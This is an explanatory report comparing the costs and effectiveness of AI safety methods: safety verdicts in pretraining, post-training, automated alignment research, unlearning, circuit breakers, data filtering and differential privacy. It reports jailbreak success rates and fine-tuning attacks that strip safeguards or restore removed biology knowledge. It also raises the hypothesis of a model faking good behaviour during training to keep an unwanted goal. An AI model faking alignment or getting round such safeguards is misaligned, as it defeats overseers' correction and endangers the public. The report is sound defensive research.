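| Stages with verdicts | Prefilling | GCG, DirectHarm4 | GCG, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
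| Both | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Post-training alone achieved between 82% and 89% of the total reduction in successful attacks. It worked even against prefilling, so much of the shallowness came from the kind of example used in ordinary safety training. Verdicts in pretraining helped only when post-training continued them, in which case they removed another 41% to 79% of the remaining successful attacks. Whether that is worth paying for depends on how much harm those attacks could do.

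### What an early start adds to a planned run

The run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 H100-hours, or $68,000 at the median price of $3.39 per hour. The synthetic documents made the run 1% longer, adding about $680. Writing them cost more. If a 32-billion-parameter model wrote 5.5 billion tokens, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token and 10% utilisation, it would need about 990 GPU-hours, or $3,400. Any reasoning the model did before writing would add to this.

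The late version needs a tenth of the documents and costs under $500 in total, including about $120 to train on 1 billion tokens. A company that has downloaded a base model (the weights from before post-training) could do the same without repeating pretraining. It would then have to do its own post-training, and the supervised part would cost about another $500 for a model of this size.

Safety verdicts are more expensive. If each 100 words of text (about 130 tokens) gets a five-token verdict, the training text becomes almost 4% longer. This adds nearly $4 million to a pretraining run that costs $100 million. Every answer also becomes about 4% longer for as long as the model is in use. The classifier, which has 0.6 billion parameters, must read the whole dataset once. This takes 12% as much compute as training a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but only 0.2% as much as training one with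 100 billion.

Spacing the verdicts further apart would save some of this money, but it makes the method less effective. In tests on a smaller model, prefilling succeeded 21% of the time with a verdict every 100 words and 39% with one every 300. Li, Tang and colleagues suggest using verdicts only in the later part of pretraining for large models, but they didn't test this. In the experiments of Sam and colleagues, even the latest switch left 240 billion tokens of training, far more than a typical midtraining stage. So the evidence that a late start gives most of the benefit comes only from the synthetic documents.

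### From small models to the frontier

The largest of these runs used about as much compute as the earlier 6.9-billion-parameter example, a tiny fraction of the compute estimated for Grok 4. None of the three studies used reinforcement learning in post-training.

The benefit of starting early might shrink or grow with model size. Li, Tang and colleagues repeated their comparison at four sizes between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. Training on verdicts in both stages produced the most robust model at every size, but larger models trained on them only in post-training were much better at recognising unsafe text than smaller ones. A large enough model might therefore learn everything it needs from the smaller post-training dataset. But Tice and colleagues cite evidence from Ji and colleagues that pretraining's influence gets stronger with model size and the amount of data. If so, starting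 early would help a frontier model more than a small one. Experiments on models with up to 7 billion parameters can't settle whether the benefit shrinks or grows at that scale.

### What post-training can fix by itself

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported strong results from post-training alone. It covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), jailbreaks and social bias. For each one, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. An earlier agent, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), had reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak.

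The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one GPU and used the score to choose the next attempt. They couldn't train the model on a stronger model's answers. The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

A method that raises a score from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks, so it was zero if any one of them failed to improve.

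The best methods reduced all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap according to Anthropic, so in the worst case about three-quarters of the problem remained. The top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with an average of 20% for proposals by experienced researchers. However, the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, and the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result.

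Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 at the reported $4 per agent-hour, and would use about 75 GPU-hours for training. Most of that goes to finding a method, since applying one to a small model takes only half an hour. About three-quarters of the methods trained the model on its own outputs, which fits the idea that the model could already behave better and needed only a little training to do so.

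Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best dataset had about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an automated safety audit, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. Anthropic describes the solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. That comparison favors the small dataset, because Sonnet 5 chose it from more than 50 attempts using the same audit that produced the 65%, and because the production procedure has to cover far more than ten failures. The early version had also received some supervised training on data relevant to alignment, so its score wasn't due to the 2,400 examples alone.

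Anthropic's Alignment Science blog has the same study under a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. "Well-characterized" is more accurate, because the agents need a benchmark to improve against and so can't work on a failure that nobody can yet measure.

### Will the change last?

Chen and colleagues provide good evidence that a small amount of post-training can change behaviour beyond the examples used. But they didn't test whether their gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, so their results don't count against the theory that later training gradually undoes such changes.

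How much this matters depends on the order of the training stages. The K2 Team, for example, did supervised fine-tuning last, after reinforcement learning. If a developer teaches conduct in such a final stage, the effect only has to last through whatever customers later do to the model, because the developer's own reinforcement learning is already finished.

Early training doesn't reliably protect a model against customers' fine-tuning either. After Li, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their model on harmful examples, it gave harmful answers to 79.5% of requests. The figure was 7% when the provider mixed in 30 of its own training examples and prompted the model to start with a verdict, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave out both measures. The synthetic documents of Tice and colleagues still had effects after harmless further training, but they didn't prevent emergent misalignment,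 in which a model trained on narrowly unsafe examples starts to behave badly in general.

Tice and colleagues give another argument for starting early that doesn't depend on final test scores. A model might pick up an unwanted goal early in post-training, recognise that it is being trained, and pretend to behave well so that training doesn't change the goal. A model that enters post-training with good tendencies may be less likely to do this. They haven't tested this idea, and their models are too weak to test it on.

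A developer with a planned run can test the more practical question. It can copy its base model, train one copy on the extra billion tokens, and put both through the same post-training, including targeted safety data and the full reinforcement learning. If the two copies behave equally well after post-training and again after a round of customer-style fine-tuning, the developer can leave the documents out of the next run. The extra pretraining is cheap, but a second round of reinforcement learning may not be, so most developers would have to run the comparison on a smaller model first.

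## Can dangerous knowledge be removed from a finished model?

Li, Tang and colleagues trained a model from the start to stop its own unsafe answers, but even this model usually gave harmful answers after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Training a model to behave well leaves dangerous knowledge in its weights, and further training can bring that knowledge out again. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights therefore has a reason to remove the knowledge too, so that the model would be little help with a weapon even if it stopped refusing.

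### Exact and approximate unlearning

Machine unlearning means removing specified knowledge from a trained model while preserving its other abilities. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe an exact and an approximate version. If *A* is the training procedure, *D* the training data and *F* the part to forget, exact unlearning requires the weights that retraining from scratch on the remaining data would produce:

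$$\theta^{*}=A(D\setminus F)$$

Approximate unlearning looks for a cheap update *U* that makes the old model behave like the retrained one:

$$f(x;U(\theta))\approx f(x;\theta^{*})$$

Retraining is the reference standard because a model can't retain what it never saw. But it means paying for the whole training run again.

The standard is also harder to define for dangerous knowledge than for, say, one person's records, because the developer wants to remove an ability and has no list of every document that contributed to it. Lee and colleagues therefore compare their results with an "oracle", a model trained on the original data after a perfect filter has removed everything directly related to the ability.

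Approximate methods usually fine-tune the finished model on two small datasets, one to forget and one to retain. Lee and colleagues tested three.

| Method | Effect on text to forget | Effect on text to retain |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Raises the prediction error | Keeps the prediction error low |
| Maximum entropy | Pushes all next tokens towards equal probability | Keeps the prediction error low |
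| RMU | Pushes the activations in chosen layers towards a random direction | Keeps the activations close to the original ones |

These methods needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, while a developer that retrains has to sort all of it.

### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking, introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), also changes the activations. It trains a LoRA adapter φ on harmful text *x*<sub>s</sub> and ordinary text *x*<sub>r</sub>, using a loss of the form

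$$c_s\,\max\!\big(0,\cos(h_{\theta,\varphi}(x_s),h_\theta(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\big\|h_{\theta,\varphi}(x_r)-h_\theta(x_r)\big\|_2$$

Here *h*<sub>θ</sub> stands for the original model's activations and *h*<sub>θ,φ</sub> for the activations with the adapter. The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If harmful text originally produced the activation (3, 4), training might change it to (4, −3), which has a cosine of 0 with the original. The later layers can't use the new activation as they used the old one, so the answer breaks down. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text unchanged. Training starts with more weight on the first term and gradually shifts it to the second.

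*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* uses 500 training steps with batches of 16 examples and LoRA at rank 16. With 300 tokens per example and equal amounts of harmful and ordinary text, training an 8-billion-parameter model this way would take about ten minutes on one H100 and cost less than a dollar.

The original experiments included refusals in the ordinary text, and leaving them out made the model more robust but damaged its abilities. Circuit breaking often makes the model's activations much larger, so a provider that runs the model itself can detect when it happens.

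### Why forgotten knowledge comes back

Tamper resistance is the amount of further training a safeguard withstands before it fails. Approximate unlearning has very little of it. According to *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning for several hundred steps or fewer consistently undid the techniques earlier researchers proposed.

Lee and colleagues found that a model trained to closely imitate one that never had the unwanted knowledge can still relearn that knowledge quickly. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on both languages, until almost no difference remained. When they then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned the language much faster.

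They also trained a network with random starting weights to match the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. All three models behaved almost identically before the extra training, so the bilingual model must have kept something useful for Korean that its answers did not reveal. The same happened when the knowledge to forget was multiplication and division. A developer therefore can't confirm that knowledge is gone just by asking the model questions.

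### Copying the model into a new network

A possible remedy is to apply an approximate unlearning method and then distil the result into a new, randomly initialised network. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The student learns the teacher's behaviour but not the knowledge that unlearning suppressed but did not remove.

Lee and colleagues found that such students relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning, and in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. How slowly they relearned it depended on how well the initial unlearning had worked. On arithmetic, the model unlearned with RMU kept 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction but still had 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for maximum entropy. The RMU model's student was also less robust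 than the maximum entropy model's.

Training a whole new network is expensive, so they developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of replacing it:

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

*N* is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old weights to give up. Distillation then repairs the damage, with an undamaged copy of the unlearned model as the teacher. A higher α makes the model more resistant to tampering, but the repair takes longer.

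At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the compute. But Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps, which leaves out the extra forward pass through the teacher in each distillation step. That pass adds 2 FLOP per parameter and token to the usual 6. If the steps are otherwise alike, UNDO needs 80–107% of the compute of retraining, so it mainly saves on labelling.

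Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. The distillation used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. Biology and cybersecurity knowledge returned more slowly than without UNDO, but the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test was 4.88% lower. Other unlearning methods had a similar trade-off between removing some knowledge and keeping the rest. They blame the short distillation and expect a developer with more compute and the original data to do better.

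Distillation makes most sense for a developer that already planned to do it. Companies often distil a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run, then release the smaller one. Removing the dangerous knowledge from the large model first, through unlearning, adds only a short fine-tuning run.

### Filtering the data before training

The other option is to keep the knowledge out of the training data from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model from the earlier cost example, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered.

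The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms from a list of 6,178, which the researchers narrowed down from technical terms that a language model extracted from 15,231 papers on sensitive biology. Documents that contain at least two of the terms go on to the second stage, where a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents selects which ones to remove. The rest, about 92% of the pretraining documents, stay in the dataset without further checks.

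In a test that included ordinary web pages, the list of terms found 98% of the sensitive documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were sensitive. Over a third of the documents in that test were sensitive. Sensitive documents are far rarer in real web text, so a larger share of the flagged documents there must be false alarms.

The list alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. Adding the classifier in midtraining reduced the midtraining share to 4.96%. With a looser classifier threshold, the full filter removed just 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the midtraining documents.

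The table compares three versions. Both biology tests use questions from WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of knowledge related to biological weapons. The second test doesn't show the model the four options together, and the researchers check which option the model assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests and on MMLU.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in midtraining | Biology, options shown | Biology, options not shown | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
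|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| List | List | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| List | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

Filtering reduced the second biology score to about the level of guessing and had little effect on general ability. The first score stayed above 30%, perhaps because the models had learned tricks for multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 of the first test's original questions, which three other language models had answered correctly from the options alone, but subtler clues may remain.

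Before any tampering, circuit breaking on an unfiltered model worked about as well, doing slightly better with the options shown and slightly worse without them. Adding latent adversarial training made little difference overall.

### How much further training the safeguards withstood

The difference was much larger after further training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of sensitive biology text, which O'Brien and colleagues say is over ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood.

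Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' biology scores. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own records could therefore disable circuit breaking without intending to. The same training would not undo filtering unless the records taught the model the missing material.

The 305 million tokens amount to only a small fraction, less than 0.06%, of the models' training data, and the researchers concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think good data would be harder to get than computing time. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and its biology questions are a fairly harmless proxy for the dangerous material.

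Other tests have found far less tamper resistance. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Training a model with about a billion parameters on 100,000 tokens of medical text was enough to cancel the filter's effect. O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood roughly 3,000 times as many tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of specific facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the text of medical papers and stopped training when it matched an unfiltered model. A model can probably close much of that gap by learning the papers' vocabulary and style. Glarou and Jaggi also used whichever learning rate undid the filter fastest, while O'Brien and colleagues used a single rate in their main attacks. The 10,000-step result is good evidence for the model and test used, but not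 a general guarantee.

Filtering's advantage over unlearning also depends on the test. Rathi and Radford (2026) used the same kind of text-prediction measure in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. At 1.8 billion parameters, their largest size, a document filter withstood only 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU. They also found that RMU lost its resistance faster than filtering as models grew, which is a bad sign for unlearning in frontier models.

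### What a filter costs

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* added less than 1% to training FLOP but took about 2,900 GPU-hours, or 18% as long as a training run.

Even 18% is too high an estimate for a developer that trains several models on the same text, because the models can share a single pass. The pass gives each flagged document a score, and the developer can apply a strict threshold for one model and a looser one for another. Split between three models, the pass adds about 6% to each model's training time.

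Size makes a larger difference. The K2 Team pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. At the same speed, filtering that much text would take about 79,000 GPU-hours, or $270,000 at the median price of $3.39 per GPU-hour. Pretraining a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token on the same text would cost about $21 million, so the filter would add 1.3% to the cost.

Labelling the data may cost more than the GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues started with papers that the makers of WMDP had already sorted into sensitive and ordinary biology. A developer that wants to filter out another subject may have to pay experts to sort documents and write test questions. If that work costs as much as WMDP did, it will come to almost four times the price of the 6.9-billion-parameter run, though this would be a small sum for a frontier developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs, filtering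 errors and damage to the quality of the dataset as obstacles to filtering at scale.

Filtering training data can't help a model that has already finished training. Repeating only midtraining with filtered data is unlikely to be enough, because the knowledge from pretraining would still be in the weights. All the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used filtered data in both stages, so the experiment doesn't show how much filtering only the midtraining data could achieve. A developer with a finished model has to choose between unlearning, distillation and a new pretraining run, and the low cost of filtering matters only if the developer chooses the new run.

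### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter throws away useful text along with dangerous text, and it misses a dangerous sentence in an otherwise harmless page. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. A classifier marks the medical words and phrases in each document. Training then ignores the model's predictions for those tokens and, in one version, also replaces the tokens with a placeholder.

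The experiments used models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Hiding the tokens made the largest model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. A document filter was equivalent to cutting the compute to about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size. The filtered models did no better than chance on two medical exams. Their scores in other subjects barely fell, apart from a slight loss in biology.

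Token filtering also made refusals easier to teach. After a little training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as an unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that a token-filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones, so developers who filter documents should check for over-refusal after safety training.

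### Training against the removed text

Glarou and Jaggi pretrained on filtered text, but after every 50 steps they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them. Their results table lists how many million medical tokens it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one.

| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then RMU | Document filter with suppression |
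|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

One extra step in 50 adds about 2% to the length of the run, which costs roughly $1,100 for the 6.9-billion-parameter example. The method also needs more memory, because the optimiser must keep separate running averages for the two kinds of step. When the researchers let both kinds share the averages, the model seemed to forget more medicine, but nearly all of that effect vanished after a few steps of further training. Sharing the averages also made the model much worse at biology.

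At the largest size, suppression made the filter withstand 20 times as many tokens, but that is still only 0.01% of the tokens in pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi ran each pretraining configuration once and used a gentler setting for the largest model, so the growth with size is promising but uncertain.

Starting late didn't make suppression weaker. At 521 million parameters, a run that began suppression after 60% of pretraining withstood 16 times as much as the document filter, compared with 13.5 times for a run that used suppression from the start. However, the late start did more harm to the model's knowledge of biology. A developer could add suppression to a run already under way if it had filtered the data from the beginning. Without a filter, suppression still helped at the smallest size, but the trade-off with general ability was much worse.

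Teaching false facts was less successful. To try to make the true facts harder to learn, O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to rewrite sensitive papers with incorrect biology, then added the rewritten papers to the midtraining data. This brought no clear benefit over filtering and often raised scores on the biology tests, perhaps because the fake papers still taught the model being trained how biologists write.

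### What a filter leaves open

A filtered model lacks the dangerous facts but can still use them if they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. A search tool could supply the same information, although a person with a search tool could find it without the model.

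Circuit breaking did prevent this. Models that had it often failed to answer even when the prompt contained the answer, so the two methods complement each other. However, no defence in the study withstood further training combined with information in the prompt.

This weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train one filtered model for everyone and connect it to a database of sensitive research only for users it has checked, such as vaccine developers.

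Filtering also works better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's 1.7-billion-parameter models, one of which had been pretrained on data without toxic and harmful text. That model was only slightly more resistant to further training than its unfiltered counterpart, and it was more vulnerable to prompts containing harmful examples. The researchers suspect that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory method, but not to be rude or to try to help with a harmful request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

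Developers of biological models already depend on filtering. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes many viral proteins. Before that study, nobody had measured how much tampering the effects of such filtering withstand. Developers of general-purpose models usually disclose less about their filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data from the pretraining text, and defers filters for particular harms to future models.

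## Can privacy be added after pretraining?

A filter can remove only the personal data it recognises in training text, and a model may memorise a phone number that the filter misses. Differential privacy (DP) instead limits how much a model can learn from any one training example, whatever the example contains. A developer can apply DP to all of pretraining or only to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with DP can cost just a few dollars, but it protects only the fine-tuning data.

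### The definition

DP compares training on a dataset *D* with training on *D′*, which is the same except for one example. The training procedure *M* includes random noise, so either dataset could lead to many different models. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

When ε is small, one example barely changes the probability of any outcome, so the finished model reveals little about whether that example was in the data. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the training data included a particular email. If we ignore δ, studying the model can raise that estimate to at most 52.5% if ε is 0.1, 88% if ε is 2 and 99.97% if ε is 8. Real attacks usually achieve less than these worst-case limits.

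The other parameter, δ, allows a small probability that the limit fails. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses one in 100 million. Developers often set it near one divided by the number of examples.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one example. If each passage of text is one example, a person whose details appear in 50 passages has much weaker protection than the value of ε suggests.

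### Why private training needs huge batches

The standard algorithm, DP-SGD, changes how each update to the weights works. Ordinary training computes one average gradient for a batch of examples. DP-SGD computes a separate gradient *g*<sub>i</sub> for each example and shortens any that is longer than a limit *C*, a step called clipping. With a limit of 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, so no example can move the weights much further than the others. The algorithm then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise *z* and divides by the batch size *B*:

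$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\mathrm{clip}_C(g_i)+\sigma C z\Big)$$

The noise hides what remains of each example's influence, and σ sets the amount of noise. After training, accounting software calculates the total ε from σ, the batch size, the number of updates and the dataset size.

Batches have to be large because the noise is divided by the batch size, *B*. If *C* is 1, the average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1. The noise affects each of the model's *P* parameters, so its length after the division is about σ√*P*/*B*. For a model with a billion parameters and a σ of 0.614, that is about 19,400/*B*. With 1,000 examples per batch, the noise would be at least 19 times as long as the gradient. With 518,000 examples, its length would be about 0.04. The benefit of larger batches is slightly smaller in practice, because they include each example more often and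 so need a larger σ for the same ε.

### VaultGemma

Google used those last settings for VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that was, at its release in September 2025, the largest open-weight language model trained with DP from the start. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

To test for memorisation, the team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. The model produced no exact or near-exact copies, while every version of Gemma trained without DP produced some.

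In Google's announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that appears in only one sequence, but it can learn one that appears in many. They recommend protecting all of a user's data together when the developer knows which data belong to whom. VaultGemma's web text doesn't have that information. Some documents appear up to seven times in its training data, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate example. For seven copies taken together, ε could be as high as 14, which is almost no formal protection.

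The table compares VaultGemma with a recent non-private model of the same size and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.09% | 61.04% | 47.91% |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.78% | 71.34% | 51.10% |
| Factual questions (TriviaQA) | 11.24% | 39.75% | 6.00% |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. The comparison is fair overall, although GPT-2 scores almost nine points higher than VaultGemma on HellaSwag.

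VaultGemma also needed far more compute than Gemma 3 1B. It trained for 100,000 updates on batches of 517,989 sequences, which comes to

$$517{,}989\times 1{,}024\times 100{,}000\approx 5.3\times10^{13}$$

tokens, or about four passes through a dataset of 13 trillion. At 6 FLOP per parameter and token, this is about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Gemma 3 1B trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. VaultGemma therefore took about 27 times as much compute. On H100s, at the useful rate and median price in the earlier examples, its run would cost about $750,000, compared with $28,000 for Gemma 3 1B.

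Neither figure is complete, because the formula leaves out both the extra work of clipping each gradient separately and the larger model that Gemma 3 1B learned from by distillation. Distillation probably also raised Gemma 3 1B's scores, so DP may not be responsible for the whole gap.

### Can better settings close the gap?

McKenna and colleagues trained versions of BERT, a small language model, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and with 18 levels of noise added during training. They then fitted a model that predicts the loss from the amount of compute, data and privacy. Settings chosen with this model use 5 to 100 times less compute than the baseline settings for similar results.

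The hundredfold compute saving is relative to a large model trained with small batches of 1,295 examples, roughly what the rules for non-private training would suggest. The saving was about fivefold compared with the best baseline, which already used a smaller model and larger batches. These baselines also used DP, so the savings don't bring the compute needed for private training close to that of ordinary training.

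With 10²² FLOP, McKenna and colleagues recommend a model of about 100 million parameters for private training, much smaller than the 10 billion or so that is best without DP. Private training with a moderate ε also typically needs 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter, whereas about 20 work well in ordinary training. VaultGemma used 53,000.

More compute eventually helps very little. With data from 100 million people and an ε of 1, the loss barely improves beyond about 10²⁰ FLOP, which costs about $240. A developer who wants a better model must then collect data from more people or accept a larger ε. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally would take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ FLOP.

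These laws come from small models trained to fill in missing words. For VaultGemma, Google modified the method and fitted a new law to further training runs. The new law predicted the model's final loss to within 1%. VaultGemma is tiny by current standards, so such laws are much less certain for a frontier model.

### Private fine-tuning

A model that already knows the language needs to learn much less from the private data. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) criticises this approach but gives an example of its success. On ImageNet, private training from scratch reached 39.2% accuracy with an ε of 8. After pretraining on 4 billion public images, private fine-tuning reached 86.8% with an ε of 1. The review *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) also reports only modest losses in usefulness when researchers fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 privately.

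Any gradient-based fine-tuning method can use DP-SGD. LoRA, which trains small added matrices, has two apparent advantages. Training 1 million parameters instead of 1 billion makes the noise vector about 32 times shorter and reduces the memory needed for each example's gradient by a factor of 1,000.

Customers of a closed model usually can't clip gradients or add noise to them, so they need a different method. One method divides the private examples among about 100 prompts, has the model answer each query once with each prompt, and adds noise to the count of votes for each answer. Each private example can affect only one vote, but every query costs about 100 times as much and uses up some of the privacy budget. Another method, PromptPATE, uses such votes to label public examples and puts the best ones in a single reusable prompt. A third, DP-OPT, has a local open model write the prompt privately.

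*Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on four tasks of sorting short texts into categories. Most of the methods used an ε of 8. The costs are for the largest task and include training and 10,000 queries.

| Method | Model | Average accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | RoBERTa Large | 89.4% | $6.15 |
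| LoRA | RoBERTa Large | 89.3% | $3.85 |
| Prompt-tuning | RoBERTa Large | 68.6% | $7.99 |
| LoRA | Vicuna 7B | 90.3% | $14.58 |
| Vote among prompts | GPT-4 Turbo | 68.2% | $138.00 |
| PromptPATE | Claude 2.1 | 84.5% | $53.60 |
| DP-OPT | GPT-3 Davinci | 81.4% | $8.10 |
| Instruction only, no private data | GPT-3 Davinci | 76.3% | $6.00 |

RoBERTa Large has only 355 million parameters, but when fine-tuned with LoRA it beat much larger closed models for less money. LoRA and full fine-tuning were almost equally accurate, so the larger total noise in full fine-tuning seems to have done little harm here.

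The comparison is somewhat unfair to the closed models. GPT-4 Turbo's average is low mainly because it scored 16.2% on a six-category task, where its API returned too few candidate tokens to reliably include the right answer. On the other three tasks it averaged 85.5%, compared with 87.7% for RoBERTa with LoRA. PromptPATE also used a much stricter ε, below 0.3. The closed models are old and prices have changed, but sending every query 100 times will remain expensive.

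Full fine-tuning had a clearer lead over LoRA on a harder task. When Hanke and colleagues trained Pythia 1B to answer questions about documents, full fine-tuning scored 70.2 for overlap with the correct answers, LoRA 64.2 and prompt-tuning 57.3. Full fine-tuning cost $138, three times as much as LoRA. On chat summarisation, a small open model with LoRA scored 39.1 for about $4, while voting with GPT-4 Turbo scored 33.4 for $3,419.

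DP limits what the finished system reveals, but it doesn't stop the provider from seeing the data. The provider of a closed model sees every query and, with most of the prompting methods, the private examples too. If a hospital tunes an open model on its own computers, the queries and the examples stay inside the hospital.

Differentially private training is also getting easier to implement. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes an open-source library with tools for clipping gradients, adding noise and tracking privacy loss. Google used the library for VaultGemma.

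### How much can an attacker still learn?

An ε of 8 is common in research but guarantees very little, so the protection has to be tested. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Pythia 1B with differential privacy and tried to identify the texts it had trained on. Their strongest attack requires training a similar model on other texts from the same source.

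The table shows how often the attack ranked a training text above one the model had not trained on. Random guessing would score 50%. "Familiar" texts resemble the pretraining data or come from it, while "unfamiliar" texts are chat transcripts and German Wikipedia articles. Prefix-tuning is similar to prompt-tuning but adds trained vectors at every layer.

| Method | Unfamiliar, ε = 8 | Familiar, ε = 8 | Unfamiliar, ε = 0.1 | Familiar, ε = 0.1 |
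|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 77% | 80% | 59% | 75% |
| Last layer only | 87% | 70% | 66% | 71% |
| LoRA | 64% | 71% | 58% | 52% |
| Prefix-tuning | 63% | 90% | 62% | 58% |

Without DP, the attack scored between 93% and 100%, so even an ε of 8 helped considerably. LoRA was the most consistent method. When Marek and colleagues compared models that predicted GitHub code equally well at an ε of 8, the attack scored 60% against LoRA and 83% against full fine-tuning.

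However, some of the scores at 0.1 are too high to measure only what the model reveals about individual texts, because a guarantee that strict should keep the average score to about 55% at most. The two groups of texts may have differed in other ways, or the training may have been less private than the calculation suggests. The exact ranking of the methods is therefore uncertain.

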